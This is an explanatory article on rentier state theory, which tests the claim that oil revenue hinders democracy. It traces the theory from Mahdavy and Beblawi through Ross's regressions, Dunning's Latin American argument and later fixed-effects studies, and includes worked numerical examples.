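# Rentier state theory: why oil money is said to hinder democracy

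## 1970 to 1987: the idea of a state that does not need its taxpayers

Rentier state theory is a political science argument about governments that live largely on money from abroad, especially from oil sales. Most governments tax their own people, and taxpayers can ask for something in return, including a say in how officials spend the money. A government with enough oil income can avoid this exchange, so the theory's proponents expect it to stay unaccountable. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the idea its modern form in 1970, and *The Rentier State* (Beblawi and Luciani 1987) developed it into a general account of the Arab oil states. Other scholars have since applied it to countries as far apart as Gabon and Indonesia, and since 2025 some writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed parts of it. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy.

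### Rent, and who collects it

In economics, "rent" is whatever land, labour or capital earns above the amount needed to keep it in its present use. *Rentierism and the Rentier State* (Cardin, 1993) starts from this definition. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $20 and costs $4 to find, pump and ship, including an ordinary profit on the money invested. The well's owner would keep pumping for $4, so the other $16 is rent. If the price drops to $12, the rent halves to $8 and the owner still pumps the oil.

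Adam Smith wrote that high or low wages and profits cause high or low prices, while high or low rent is the effect of those prices. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, quotes the passage and adds that he intends no reproach, since every economy contains some rent. The political argument depends on who pays the rent and who collects it. External rent is rent paid by foreign buyers, firms or governments, and a rentier state draws a large part of its revenue from it. Oil is the main source, but Suez Canal fees, pipeline transit charges and foreign aid can also count.

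### Taxes in exchange for a voice

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) traces the political half of the theory to studies of early modern England and France, by Charles Tilly among others, which argued that demands for representation grew out of the sovereign's attempts to raise taxes. Kings needed money for wars, and much of the wealth in the kingdom belonged to other people. *Building Leviathan* (Bräutigam 2002) recounts that the English barons who paid wanted a greater say in government and better protection for their property, and had both by 1688. The economic historians North and Thomas, whom Bräutigam quotes, thought the key was that the Crown could not increase its revenue by other means.

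*A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) formally models the bargain. If a ruler tries to seize wealth, its owners can hide it or move it. The ruler may collect more by deferring to their wishes on policy, because they will then pay more willingly. Owners get better terms the more mobile their assets are, so a merchant who can take ships and silver to another port gets better terms than a landowner who cannot move the fields.

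This argument is narrower than the slogan about taxation and representation suggests. In Bates and Lien's model, control over policy goes to particular groups whose wealth the state wants and may lose. The barons of 1688, for example, were a small part of the English population. Oil also changes whom the ruler bargains with. An oilfield cannot leave the country, and in most producing countries the state owns it. The ruler must bargain over shares of the rent with the foreign company that pumps the oil, and citizens take no part in that negotiation.

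### Mahdavy's Iran

The phrase "rentier state" was decades old when Mahdavy used it. Lenin, in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, written in 1916, applied it to creditor countries such as Britain, France and Holland, whose investors lived on interest from loans abroad. That money also came from foreigners, but it went to private bondholders, and Lenin's subject was the decay of capitalism. Lenin also quotes the English writer J. A. Hobson on empires that used their colonies' wealth to "bribe" the lower classes at home "into acquiescence", which is close to what later writers would claim about oil money.

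Mahdavy extended the term "rentier" from bondholders to states. He defined a rentier state, in a passage Ross quotes, as one that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". He thought most Middle Eastern countries fit this definition, and he had personal reasons to choose Iran as his example. In *Petroleum and Progress in Iran*, Brew describes Mahdavy's years in the country's Economic Bureau, where he helped draft a $1 billion development plan that relied on oil revenues of about $400 million a year. In 1962 the shah pushed the bureau aside in favour of his own land distribution programme. Mahdavy resigned in 1964 and worked for the student movement against the shah. His 1970 essay is therefore partly an account of a budget he had helped to plan before the shah took it over.

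Mahdavy treated 1950 to 1956 as a landmark because, at least in Iran, the structure and sources of growth were different afterwards. Figures in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Economy ix* help to explain why he chose those years. Oil made up more than 60 per cent of Iran's exports in most years between 1921 and 1941. But it never brought in more than 15 per cent of government revenue between 1910 and 1950, because under the concession most of the money stayed with the British company. Iran nationalized its oil in 1951 and lost most of its sales in the boycott that followed. In 1954, a year after a coup that the CIA had helped to organize, it signed an agreement with a consortium of Western companies that split the profits roughly in half. By Brew's account, revenues then rose steadily to $1 billion in 1970. Iran had exported oil for four decades before it became a rentier state, which happened when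 the government began to collect much of the rent that had gone to the company.

Mahdavy's *The Patterns and Problems of Economic Development in Rentier States* is less about democracy than its later fame suggests. It opens as economic history, with a search for regularities in how countries develop. Brew, writing with the shah's fall in 1979 in view, puts the politics first and reads Mahdavy as arguing that a financially independent monarchy needed no popular mandate, and that poverty and discontent would return if the oil money slowed, perhaps even as revolution. Both themes are in the essay, but its starting question was why a country with so much foreign exchange might still fail to build a productive economy. Ross complains that later writers often conflated the claim about development with the claim about democracy.

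### Beblawi's four conditions

Beblawi, then chairman of the Export Development Bank of Egypt, tightened the definition. His first condition was that rent must predominate in the economy. He gave no figure for this and called it a matter of judgement.

Second, the rent must come from abroad. Landlords who live on domestic rent depend on farmers and manufacturers to pay it, so they lose their income if production fails. Rent paid by foreign buyers can keep an economy going even when hardly anyone at home produces much.

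The third condition is that a small group generates the wealth and everybody else distributes or spends it. Beblawi estimated that oil employed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force in the Arab oil states but contributed 60 to 80 per cent of their gross domestic product (GDP). A country that earns its foreign income from tourism does not qualify if most of its people help produce that income. Ross points out that the definition fits many exporters of other minerals but not crop exporters, which employ many workers and whose earnings go mostly to private sellers.

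Finally, the government must be the main recipient of the rent. Beblawi thought this followed from the third condition, because whoever controls such a concentrated source of wealth can use it to take political power unless the rulers take the wealth first. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of government revenue in the Arab oil states. Money that migrant workers send home does not meet this condition, because it goes to families.

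Beblawi did not always keep to these limits. The essay calls Egypt a "semi-rentier" state because about 45 per cent of its GDP came from oil, the Suez Canal, foreign aid, workers' remittances and tourism. Remittances and tourism fit poorly with the conditions just described. Under this looser usage, the concept covers nearly the whole Arab world, but it becomes much harder to say what evidence would count against it.

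Beblawi also claimed that such economies breed a "rentier mentality", in which people stop connecting reward with work and risk, and see income as a matter of luck or position. He gave several examples from the Gulf. Governments bought land from citizens at prices that had little to do with market value. Foreigners could practise many trades only under the name of a local sponsor, who took a share of the proceeds. When the Kuwaiti government allotted each citizen shares in new companies, people who did not want theirs sold the right to them, using their citizenship certificates as proof. After Kuwait's unofficial stock market, the Souk al-Manakh, crashed in 1982, the government compensated "small" investors, a category that included anyone owed up to about $6.75 million.

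These examples show people responding sensibly to the rules they face. If the state will buy land at any price, speculating in land is good business and requires no special outlook. Beblawi's own remarks on expatriates support this, since they lived in the same countries but worked for their pay because nobody offered them income without work. Neither the four conditions nor the argument about taxes depends on a rentier mentality.

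### Luciani's two kinds of state

Luciani's chapter in the 1987 book sorted states by what they have to do to survive. Production states tax their domestic economies, while allocation states receive their income from abroad and mainly distribute it. Luciani classed a state as an allocation state if it got more than 40 per cent of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources and its spending was a substantial part of GDP. Cardin later used 50 per cent for rentier states and admitted that the figure was arbitrary. The choice of threshold doesn't affect how Gulf governments at 90 per cent are classified, but it can matter for countries closer to the threshold.

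The source of a state's revenue should affect its policy, as an invented example shows. State A has oil and taxes its people lightly, while state B has no oil.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic economy | 200 | 400 |
| Tax rate | 10% | 25% |
| Tax revenue | 20 | 100 |
| Oil revenue | 80 | 0 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Total revenue after the domestic economy grows by 10% | 102 | 110 |

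Suppose governments A and B each have a budget of 100. A gets 80 from oil and 20 from domestic taxes, while B gets all its revenue from domestic taxes. If both economies grow by 10 per cent and tax rates stay fixed, A's revenue rises by 2 and B's by 10. B therefore has more reason to care about roads, courts and schools that make its people productive. A 10 per cent rise in oil income would bring A 8 more, four times what it gets from the same growth in its domestic economy. A could gain more from domestic growth by raising its tax rate from 10 to 25 per cent, which would yield an extra 30 on an economy of 200, but then it would have to ask its citizens for the money.

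Luciani argued that such a state needs no economic policy and that "all it needs is an expenditure policy", a line Gray quotes in *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*. Gray thinks this was probably true of the Gulf from the 1950s to the mid-1980s but no longer is. Saudi Arabia's population roughly doubled in the three decades after 1980, young people needed jobs, and Gulf governments began to promote other industries to secure their own survival. The arithmetic above leaves out that motive because it counts only revenue. It shows that rulers have a weak fiscal reason to foster the economy, but they may have other reasons to do so.

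Luciani reversed the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation". He argued that the question of democracy persists in states that live on taxes but need not arise in those that live on allocation. Okruhlik (1999), in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition*, sums up the position by saying that democracy "is not a problem for allocation states". Beblawi agreed that citizens who pay almost no tax ask for much less political participation. Neither tested the claim across countries in 1987. Ross later separated its mechanisms to test them one by one.

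### Revolts without parliaments

The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that the European account, in which taxation led to demands for representation, applied to the Middle East. People there had paid often harsh taxes for centuries and had sometimes revolted against them, peasants especially. Yet Waterbury, quoted by Ross, saw "no translation of tax burden into pressures for democratization". Writing on taxation and governance in 2004, Moore likewise found that taxpayers in poorer countries had not organized politically as those in rich industrial countries had.

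Defenders of the theory can reply that they need only a weaker claim than the one Waterbury attacked. They need to show that people who pay no tax lack one means of pressure on the state, since they have no taxes to withhold, but not that taxes produce democracy. The weaker claim is compatible with a region full of taxed but undemocratic countries.

The reply is logically sound, but it does not answer Waterbury's evidence. If taxpayers in these societies had never got anything in return for their taxes, oil took away a means of pressure that nobody had been able to use. The theory therefore needs cases in which taxpayers, or others who financed the ruler, had some influence over him. Ross mentions Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants whose money the rulers had relied on. These merchants resemble the holders of mobile wealth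 in Bates and Lien's model far more than Waterbury's peasants do. Laurie Brand found the reverse in Jordan, where pressure for representation grew after foreign aid and remittances fell in the 1980s.

Kato (2018) studied what happened after countries introduced value-added tax, weighting the comparison to allow for other factors that might affect both the tax and a change of regime. Taxation was still linked to democratization after this adjustment. There was also evidence that riots after the tax was introduced could themselves help bring about democracy, so revolt and democratization are not always alternatives. These findings count against Waterbury's doubt as a general claim, but they do not settle the matter for the Middle East.

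People who pay no taxes may find other ways to press a government, and Okruhlik shows that in Saudi Arabia they did. The state spent oil money on some regions and religious groups and neglected others, which made it enemies. Shi'a towns in the oil-producing Eastern Province rioted in 1979 and 1980 after years of poor schools, few hospitals and harsh governors. The state kept funding religious universities through the lean years of the 1980s, and early opposition to the royal family formed inside them. Okruhlik concludes that rent does not buy a quiet population, which counts against the idea that governments can simply pay people off. It counts less against the weaker claim about taxes. After armed militants seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca in 1979, the ruling family promised a consultative assembly. In the following years it gave the religious police more power instead, and there were no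 taxpayers who could withhold money until it kept its promise.

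## 2001 to 2008: Ross's statistical test and Dunning's case that oil can support democracy

Evidence from the Arab oil states alone could not show whether oil keeps governments unaccountable. Almost every government in the Middle East had been authoritarian since independence, with or without oil, so there were hardly any democracies to compare. These countries also shared other things that might explain the pattern, such as religion and a colonial past. Some of the best-known global studies of democracy had left the oil states out. Ross notes that one research team dropped every country that earned more than half its export income from fuel, which removed six states, all on the Arabian Peninsula. He included them and compared them with the rest of the world.

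### Ross's test

Ross's data cover 113 states between 1971 and 1997. His main analysis uses 2,183 observations, each for one country in one year. He rated governments with the Polity score, a standard measure of how leaders gain office and what limits they face. He rescaled it to run from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). His oil variable is the value of exported oil, gas and coal as a percentage of GDP.

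Ross's equation estimates a country's score from its oil exports, other mineral exports, logarithm of income per head, and score five years earlier. He also included the Muslim share of the population, membership of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, mostly rich Western countries), and an adjustment for each calendar year to account for worldwide events such as the end of the cold war. The five-year gap makes it less likely that Ross was mistaking an effect of dictatorship for a cause of it. With a one-year gap, oil still had a significant negative effect, but a country's previous score predicted most of its present one.

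The coefficient on oil was -0.0346, meaning that among countries alike in the other respects, each extra percentage point of GDP in oil exports went with a democracy score lower by that amount. Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait exported fuel worth about 45 per cent of GDP, so the implied loss is 45 × 0.0346, or roughly 1.5 points on the ten-point scale. The same dependence on copper or other minerals would imply a loss of about 2.1 points.

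A new oilfield also makes a country richer, and in Ross's data higher income was associated with more democracy. His example is a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 a head, the sample average, and therefore an economy of $34.4 billion. It finds a field that yields $10 billion of exports a year. The economy grows to $44.4 billion and oil makes up 22.5 per cent of it, which lowers the country's democracy score by 22.5 × 0.0346 = 0.78 points. The extra income raises the score by 0.922 (the income coefficient) times the natural logarithm of 44.4/34.4, or 0.24 points, leaving a net loss of 0.54 points.

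Ross also gave results for two other countries of the same size with the same discovery, one poorer and one richer. The table shows his results next to those from the same arithmetic, which differ slightly from his for these two countries.

| Income per head before the discovery | Oil exports as a share of GDP afterwards | Loss from oil | Gain from income | Net loss | Net loss given by Ross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
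| $800 | 38.5% | 1.33 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| $1,720 | 22.5% | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| $8,000 | 5.9% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Ross concluded that oil does more damage in poor countries than in rich ones, and pointed out that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway or Britain. But he used one oil coefficient for all countries and did not estimate separate effects for rich and poor ones. The estimated loss is larger in a poor country because the same $10 billion is a larger share of a smaller economy. His claim that the first barrels do the most harm also follows from how he set up the equation. In the middle case, a second field of the same size would lower the democracy score by only about another 0.31 points, because oil's share of GDP rises more slowly as the economy grows. Both claims are plausible, but they are consequences of the model and not independent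 findings.

The oil result held up under several checks. Exports of food and other farm products had no negative effect, which is consistent with Beblawi's definition. Very small states such as Brunei and Qatar did not account for the result. Controlling for a country's location in the Middle East or sub-Saharan Africa shrank the oil coefficient to -0.0209, and controlling for the Arabian Peninsula instead of the wider Middle East shrank it to -0.0138, but it stayed statistically significant both times.

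Those last checks also show that oil leaves much unexplained. Being in the Middle East was associated with a score 3.65 points lower, while oil exports of 45 per cent of GDP were associated with a score less than one point lower in the same equation. Ross thought the region's history and culture also mattered a great deal. He reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time. This became the main point of dispute after 2011.

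### Which mechanism?

If oil hinders democracy because it lets governments do without taxes, it should make less difference among countries that rely on taxes to the same degree. Ross applied this logic to each mechanism by adding a measure of taxation, spending or military strength to the equation and checking whether the oil coefficient shrank. Because these data were missing for many countries, he compared each result with the original equation run on the same smaller sample.

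The taxation effect, in which people who pay little tax demand less accountability and representation, was the best supported of the mechanisms Ross tested. Ross measured the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, income, profits and capital gains. Countries with a higher share were more democratic, and including this measure cut the oil coefficient by 17 per cent. But this result used tax figures from one year earlier. With figures from two or three years earlier, the association shrank and lost its statistical significance. Ross inferred that people respond to a tax rise right away or not at all, which fits poorly with a theory that grew out of long struggles between European kings and their subjects. The measure also leaves out customs duties, though people who pay them have as much reason to complain as people who pay sales tax.

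Under the spending effect, rent pays for benefits and patronage that weaken the pressure for democracy. Ross cites studies of Mexico, where the oil boom of the 1970s helped to sustain one-party rule. He used government consumption (state spending on wages and purchases) as a share of GDP to measure this effect. Higher consumption went with less democracy, even three years later, and including it cut the oil coefficient by 7 per cent. This is a crude measure of patronage because it counts a nurse's salary the same as that of an official hired as a political favour, and it omits cash handouts such as Kuwait's payments to investors after the 1982 crash.

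The third part of the rentier effect is the group-formation effect, in which a rich state prevents the growth of social groups independent of it. Ross had no good data on such groups, so he used the government's share of the economy, reasoning that a bigger state leaves less room for them. Countries with bigger governments did move less towards democracy, but the oil coefficient did not change. Ross counted this result as consistent with the theory, but the support is weak because the unchanged coefficient gives no sign that oil works through the size of government.

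Ross then tested the repression effect, in which rent pays for forces that suppress demands for democracy. In the Republic of Congo, for example, an oil boom in the 1990s allowed the government to build up the army and train a special presidential guard. Across his sample, oil exporters spent a larger share of national income on the military, and controlling for this spending cut the oil coefficient by 6 per cent. But they did not have more soldiers relative to their workforce, and controlling for the number of soldiers made the oil coefficient 7 per cent larger. Exporters of other minerals spent less on the military than comparable countries. Military budgets also pay for defence against neighbours, so they are a poor measure of repression.

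The modernization effect is the idea that growth based on resources fails to bring the changes in work and education that favour democracy, whatever the government does with the money. Ross tested eleven indicators of modernization. Countries where more men and women worked in industry, or more men worked in services, were more democratic, but countries where more women worked in services were less democratic. School and college enrolment, life expectancy, urbanization and television ownership made no significant difference, and countries with more telephones were less democratic. Even the results on work are hard to interpret, because oil had no significant link with democracy in the smaller samples for which Ross had employment data, so there was no clear oil effect for employment to explain.

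Ross called his evidence on mechanisms "suggestive, not conclusive". Nearly all the new measures shrank the sample, in some cases to as few as 426 observations, and the countries that remained tended to be richer, more democratic and more Western, where the theory matters least. The reductions of 17, 7 and 6 per cent come from different samples and may overlap. Even if they could be added, they would account for less than a third of the association between oil and autocracy. His test supported the claim that oil states were less democratic much better than it supported any particular explanation.

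### Oil and the fear of taxes

Venezuela had long been hard to reconcile with the claim that oil hinders democracy. It was one of the world's oldest oil exporters, yet it remained a democracy in the 1960s and 1970s while coups ended one South American democracy after another. Many specialists on the country partly credited oil. In *Does Oil Promote Democracy?*, the opening chapter of his 2008 book *Crude Democracy*, Thad Dunning tried to explain both Venezuela and the Gulf with one theory.

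Dunning accepts the rentier theorists' account of public finance, in which oil money goes to the state and takes the place of taxes. He disagrees about the political result because he focuses on rich people who already live in a democracy and might overthrow it to escape taxes, whereas Luciani's rule of "no representation without taxation" concerns citizens who might demand a say in government.

In Dunning's model, a relatively poor majority first decides how to distribute the oil rents and how heavily to tax private income. The rich then decide whether to support a coup. A coup may fail and land them in prison or exile, but if it succeeds, they control both the rents and the tax rate. Rents therefore give the rich more reason to seize power, but they also let the majority pay for what it wants while taxing the rich less.

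A simplified example with invented numbers shows how either effect can outweigh the other. Suppose the rich receive none of the rents under democracy, but after a coup they take all of them and pay no tax. Their private income is 100 and, without oil, the majority taxes it at 40 per cent, so a coup would save them 40. Now suppose the state receives oil rents of 20 and the majority cuts the tax to 10 per cent. A coup would then save the rich 10 in tax and bring them 20 in rents, a gain of 30. If they considered the risks of a coup equivalent to a loss of 35, they would have attempted one before the oil arrived but not afterwards.

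If the rich in the same country have a private income of only 30, oil makes a coup more likely rather than less likely. Without oil, a coup saves them 12 in taxes. With oil, it saves them 3 in taxes and gives them 20 in rents, for a total gain of 23. The two effects balance when private income is about 67, because the tax cut of 30 percentage points that comes with oil is then worth about 20, the same as the rents.

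Dunning's full argument also considers what the rich expect to happen later. They can organize a coup only at certain moments. While the danger lasts, the majority can promise them a share of the rents, but it may break the promise once the danger has passed, so the rich have a reason to act while they can. Oil also lowers the taxes they expect to pay later, when they may no longer be able to threaten a coup, and this makes democracy easier for them to accept.

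Oil should therefore do most for democracy where private wealth outside the resource sector is very unequal and the non-resource economy is large compared with the rents. Inequality gives the rich more to fear from taxation, and a large non-resource economy makes oil a smaller part of what they could gain. Much of Latin America fits this description. *Is oil bad for democracy?* (2011), a blog post about the book, names Equatorial Guinea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as opposite cases, where oil is "the only game in town". Dunning also distinguishes countries that are rich in resources from those that depend on them. Australia and Canada have plenty of minerals but also many other sources of income.

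Dunning's cross-country results qualify Ross's conclusion but don't overturn it. In the later chapter *The Democratic Effect of Rents*, he reports that oil rents promote authoritarianism on balance when the conditions in his theory are at their average values, but can promote democracy under the conditions he describes. In Latin America, he found that resource wealth went with more democracy. Ross called the argument compelling in an endorsement on the publisher's page for Dunning's book. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, whose 2007 work Dunning discusses, also found a mostly positive relationship in Latin America between democracy and fiscal reliance, the share of government revenue that comes from oil, gas or minerals, though they thought the average effect was close to zero.

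The inequality condition is hard to test. Kevin Morrison, who used a related theory in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009), describes inequality data as notoriously poor and available for only some countries and years. Testing Dunning's theory requires even more specific data, on inequality outside the resource sector. Cross-country results based on such data are less secure than those based on export statistics, so his argument relies heavily on his case studies.

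### Venezuela and its oil money

In Venezuela, conflict between rich and poor was mildest during the oil boom of the 1970s, when the state had the most to spend. Oil revenue plummeted in the 1980s and fell further in the 1990s, and Dunning connects this decline with the growing instability of Venezuelan democracy. Hugo Chávez rose to power after the decline. Dunning also attributes the attempted coup against Chávez in 2002 partly to falling revenue, which put more pressure on the government to take from the rich. According to Dunning, expropriations under Chávez became more common when oil prices fell, while promises of redistribution often went unfulfilled in good years.

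Later events in Venezuela fit Dunning's theory less well. *Is oil bad for democracy?* points out that by early 2011 oil prices had been rising, but redistribution and authoritarian rule seemed to have increased too. The theory might still hold, because output was falling, so higher prices did not necessarily bring the state more money, and Chávez may have raised people's expectations faster than oil could meet them. But if supporters can explain a rise in authoritarianism by either low revenue or high expectations, Venezuela cannot test the theory without a separate measure of expectations.

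Besides Venezuela, Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) examines Chile, Bolivia and Ecuador, along with Botswana, a diamond exporter that meets the same conditions. In the four Latin American countries, he found that democracy was more stable when rents were higher. Comparing a country with its own past avoids many of the differences that complicate a comparison between, say, Ecuador and Kuwait. But it does not rule out the effects of other changes at the same time, such as a general economic slump when oil prices fell.

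Even if Dunning is completely right, he has not refuted all of the older theory. A country can hold competitive elections for decades while its officials waste or steal the oil money, and the blog post suggests that democracies financed by rent are prone to corruption. Mahdavy's and Luciani's successors can accept that oil helped Venezuela avoid coups and still argue that it weakened citizens' control over how the government spent the money.

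### Does oil protect whoever is in power?

Morrison doubted that oil particularly favoured either dictatorship or democracy. It gives governments money they do not have to raise in taxes, as do foreign aid and borrowing. He added up these sources of non-tax revenue and found that they paid for 27 per cent of government spending on average. He reasoned that a dictator can use the money to placate poor citizens, who are the main threat to his rule, while the majority in a democracy can use it to lower taxes on the rich, who are the main threat there. The first argument resembles Ross's spending effect and the second is close to Dunning's argument, but Morrison expected non-tax revenue to help both kinds of government last longer.

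He tested this on data from 1973 to 2001, with 104 countries in the main analysis. He defined a regime change as a move of at least three points on the Polity score, which in his study runs from -10 to 10. Regime changes were less likely where governments had more non-tax revenue. For an autocracy with a score of -7, a fall from the 90th to the 10th percentile of non-tax revenue raised the estimated probability of a change by 132 per cent. For a democracy with a score of 7, the increase was 1,171 per cent, a figure that is so large partly because regime changes are rare, occurring in only about 5 per cent of his observations. As he had predicted, non-tax revenue was also associated with lower income taxes in democracies and higher social spending in dictatorships.

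These results do not transfer directly to oil. Morrison's measure of non-tax revenue had a correlation of only 0.18 with oil exports as a share of GDP, and his examples of governments with substantial non-tax revenue include Japan and Greece, which have hardly any oil. When he tested the main parts of this revenue separately, income from state-owned enterprises, which include national oil companies, made regimes more stable, as did foreign aid. His theory also leaves out the danger at the centre of Dunning's, that large oil revenues might themselves tempt people to seize power.

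If Morrison is right, Ross's average could be correct but misleading. Ten of the fifteen most oil-reliant states on Ross's list are in the Middle East, where nearly every government was already authoritarian. Money that helped all governments survive would keep those autocracies in place, and in a comparison across countries it would appear to hinder democracy. The two views differ on what happens when the oil runs out. Mexico was a new democracy with rapidly shrinking oil reserves when Morrison wrote. Anyone who believed that oil hinders democracy should have welcomed the decline, but Morrison feared that Mexicans would press the government to take more from the rich, and that the rich might then turn against democracy.

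## 2011 onwards: does the effect survive when countries are followed over time?

Ross's main results came largely from comparing oil states with other countries. Such comparisons can mislead if a condition that predates the oil explains both a country's reliance on it and its lack of democracy. For example, a government too weak to tax its farmers and merchants has a strong reason to let a foreign company drill on generous terms, and democracy may also be less likely to develop under a state that weak. Oil and autocracy would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

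Two made-up countries show how country fixed effects deal with this problem. A weak state scores 20 out of 100 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while a strong state without oil scores 70 throughout. Comparing the two would make oil appear to lower the democracy score by 50 points. Fixed effects compare each country with its own average over time, so the 50-point gap drops out and the estimated effect of oil is zero. The method removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its colonial past, even if nobody has measured it, but it cannot remove the influence of causes that change over time.

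In footnote 58 of his 2001 article, Ross reported that both oil and other minerals lost their significance in a fixed-effects model. Only income and a country's previous democracy score kept theirs, which made the result weak evidence against the theory. His data covered 27 years, and a country whose government hardly changed in that time offers little to compare.

### Two centuries of data

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo assembled a much longer record for *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), covering 168 countries from 1800 to 2006. It includes oil income per head and, for 18 countries, fiscal reliance. They argued that a theory about what oil does to a country should be tested on changes within countries.

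They began by plotting resource income against the Polity score in 53 resource-reliant states. In eight, democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher, as the theory predicts. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern.

Their main regression on oil income covers 163 countries and uses a Polity score rescaled to run from 0 to 100. It relates a country's oil income per head to the change in its score over the following year. It controls for country fixed effects, worldwide events in each year, income, population, civil war and the spread of democracy in the region and the world. Contrary to the theory's prediction, each extra $1,000 of oil income per head went with a change in score that was 0.055 points higher. In the same model, scores close 8.7 per cent of the gap to their usual level each year, so a lasting rise of that size in oil income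 would eventually add 0.055 / 0.087, or about 0.6 points, which is a negligible gain on a scale of 100.

Iran's fiscal reliance averaged 66 per cent in the decade before the revolution of 1979, and the shah still fell. Because the revolution replaced one autocracy with another, it counts against the claim that oil keeps rulers in power, but much less against the claim that it hinders democracy. The early case studies also did not treat money as enough by itself. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, recall that Theda Skocpol attributed the revolution to the shah's having no independent social class as an ally. They find the same emphasis on coalitions throughout the early studies of Middle Eastern oil states.

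### When governments began to collect the rent

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used Haber and Menaldo's own data to argue that two centuries is too long to treat as a single period. No country produced oil between 1800 and 1860. In 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars), compared with 49 in 2006.

Even where there was oil, governments often received little of the rent. Until the late 1960s a few large Western companies controlled most production outside the West, along with the shipping and marketing. They kept most of the rent through favourable contracts and the prices they charged their own subsidiaries. Then governments renegotiated the contracts or seized the companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate by Bernard Mommer that expropriation raised governments' share of oil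 profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If the theory is about states that live on rent, most of the two centuries Haber and Menaldo study come from a time when few such states existed.

The rates at which countries became democratic fit this argument. The table shows the annual rate of democratic transitions, in per cent, for countries above and below each of two levels of oil income per head.

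| Period | Above $100 | Below $100 | Above $500 | Below $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.74 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 1981–2002 | 1.56 | 3.70 | 0.74 | 3.51 |

After 1980, countries without much oil made transitions to democracy at more than twice the rate of the producers above $100. Most of that gap opened because the rate rose in the countries without much oil. The producers' rate hardly changed, going from 1.74 to 1.56 per cent, although it fell by more than half among those above $500. It is therefore more accurate to say that most producers missed the worldwide wave of democratization in the 1980s and 1990s than that oil began to push them away from democracy.

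This is also why Andersen and Ross rejected Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country plots. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster toward democracy. Oil could have slowed democratization in the oil states without preventing it, and plots that follow only those states can't show this.

The objection applies to the 53 plots and the tests on the 18 countries with figures for fiscal reliance. It does not apply to the large regression, which includes countries without oil, or to a further test in which Haber and Menaldo compared each producer with neighbours that did not rely on resources. To overturn those results, Andersen and Ross needed to show that the effect of oil had changed.

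They did so by letting the estimated effect of oil take one value up to a chosen year and another afterwards. In Haber and Menaldo's main regression, with the break set at 1980, oil's effect turned negative in the later period but was not statistically significant. It was significant when the break was set at 1982, 1984, 1986, 1988 or 1990. There was no sign of a change when the break was set before 1976.

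Andersen and Ross preferred to look five years ahead because they thought one year was too short for money to change a government, partly because many oil states have savings funds that smooth out their budgets. With the break at 1980, a rise in oil income of one standard deviation ($2,618 per head) went with a fall of 1 point over five years on the 0 to 100 democracy scale. With the break at 1984, the fall was 4.7 points. The sign of the estimate is fairly steady, but moving the break by four years changed its size almost fivefold.

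Their long-run figures are also puzzling. With the 1980 break, they put the eventual fall at 0.6 points, which is less than the fall after five years. In their model a country's score depends partly on its score five years before, with a coefficient of 0.595, so the effect of a lasting rise in oil income should build up. The usual formula gives an eventual fall of 1 / (1 − 0.595), or about 2.5 points. Even so, oil explains little of these countries' politics. With the best-fitting break year, it accounted for about 3 per cent of the changes in score among consistent producers after 1984.

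The case for nationalization as the cause rests on timing. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove it without better data on when each government took control. They chose not to use separate dates for each country because the transfer often took five or ten years. Oil prices also rose sharply in 1973–74 and 1978–79, so even a government that had owned its oil all along would have become much richer. Researchers would have to compare countries that nationalized early with countries that did so late or never to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of price.

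Menaldo's later book, *The Institutions Curse* (2016), argues that countries come to rely on resources because their states are weak and their institutions are poor. In the University of Washington's *Book by political scientist Victor Menaldo debunks notion of resource curse* (2016), he explains that weak governments give foreign companies costly concessions to support exploration, which gives their countries an advantage over stable ones in finding oil. He also thinks that the oil, once found, can help such countries build a capable state and even democracy.

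Menaldo's argument is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons between oil states and others, but it explains the divergence after 1980 less well. Institutions inherited from a colonial past already existed in 1960, when oil producers were about as likely as other countries to become democratic. Menaldo would also need to explain why old institutional weaknesses began to matter for oil states just when other countries were democratizing.

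### Who is the oil protecting rulers from?

A Polity score can change while the same people stay in charge, so several political scientists studied instead whether one kind of government replaced another. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) classified 166 countries as democracies or autocracies in each year between 1816 and 2006. They estimated how a country's dependence on resources, measured as resource income divided by GDP, affected its chance of being a democracy the following year, and they let the effect differ between existing democracies and autocracies.

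Among autocracies the coefficient was −5.13. If an autocracy's resource income doubles from 5 per cent of GDP, roughly Egypt's level, to 10 per cent, the odds of democracy the next year are multiplied by e^(−5.13 × 0.05), or 0.77. A 5 per cent chance of democracy would fall to a little under 4 per cent. For a country that starts at 25 per cent of GDP, doubling cuts the same 5 per cent chance to less than 2 per cent. Among democracies the coefficient was close to zero (−5.13 + 4.88 = −0.25), so on average resource income made no appreciable difference to whether democracy survived. Dunning's argument, however, concerns only democracies that meet certain conditions.

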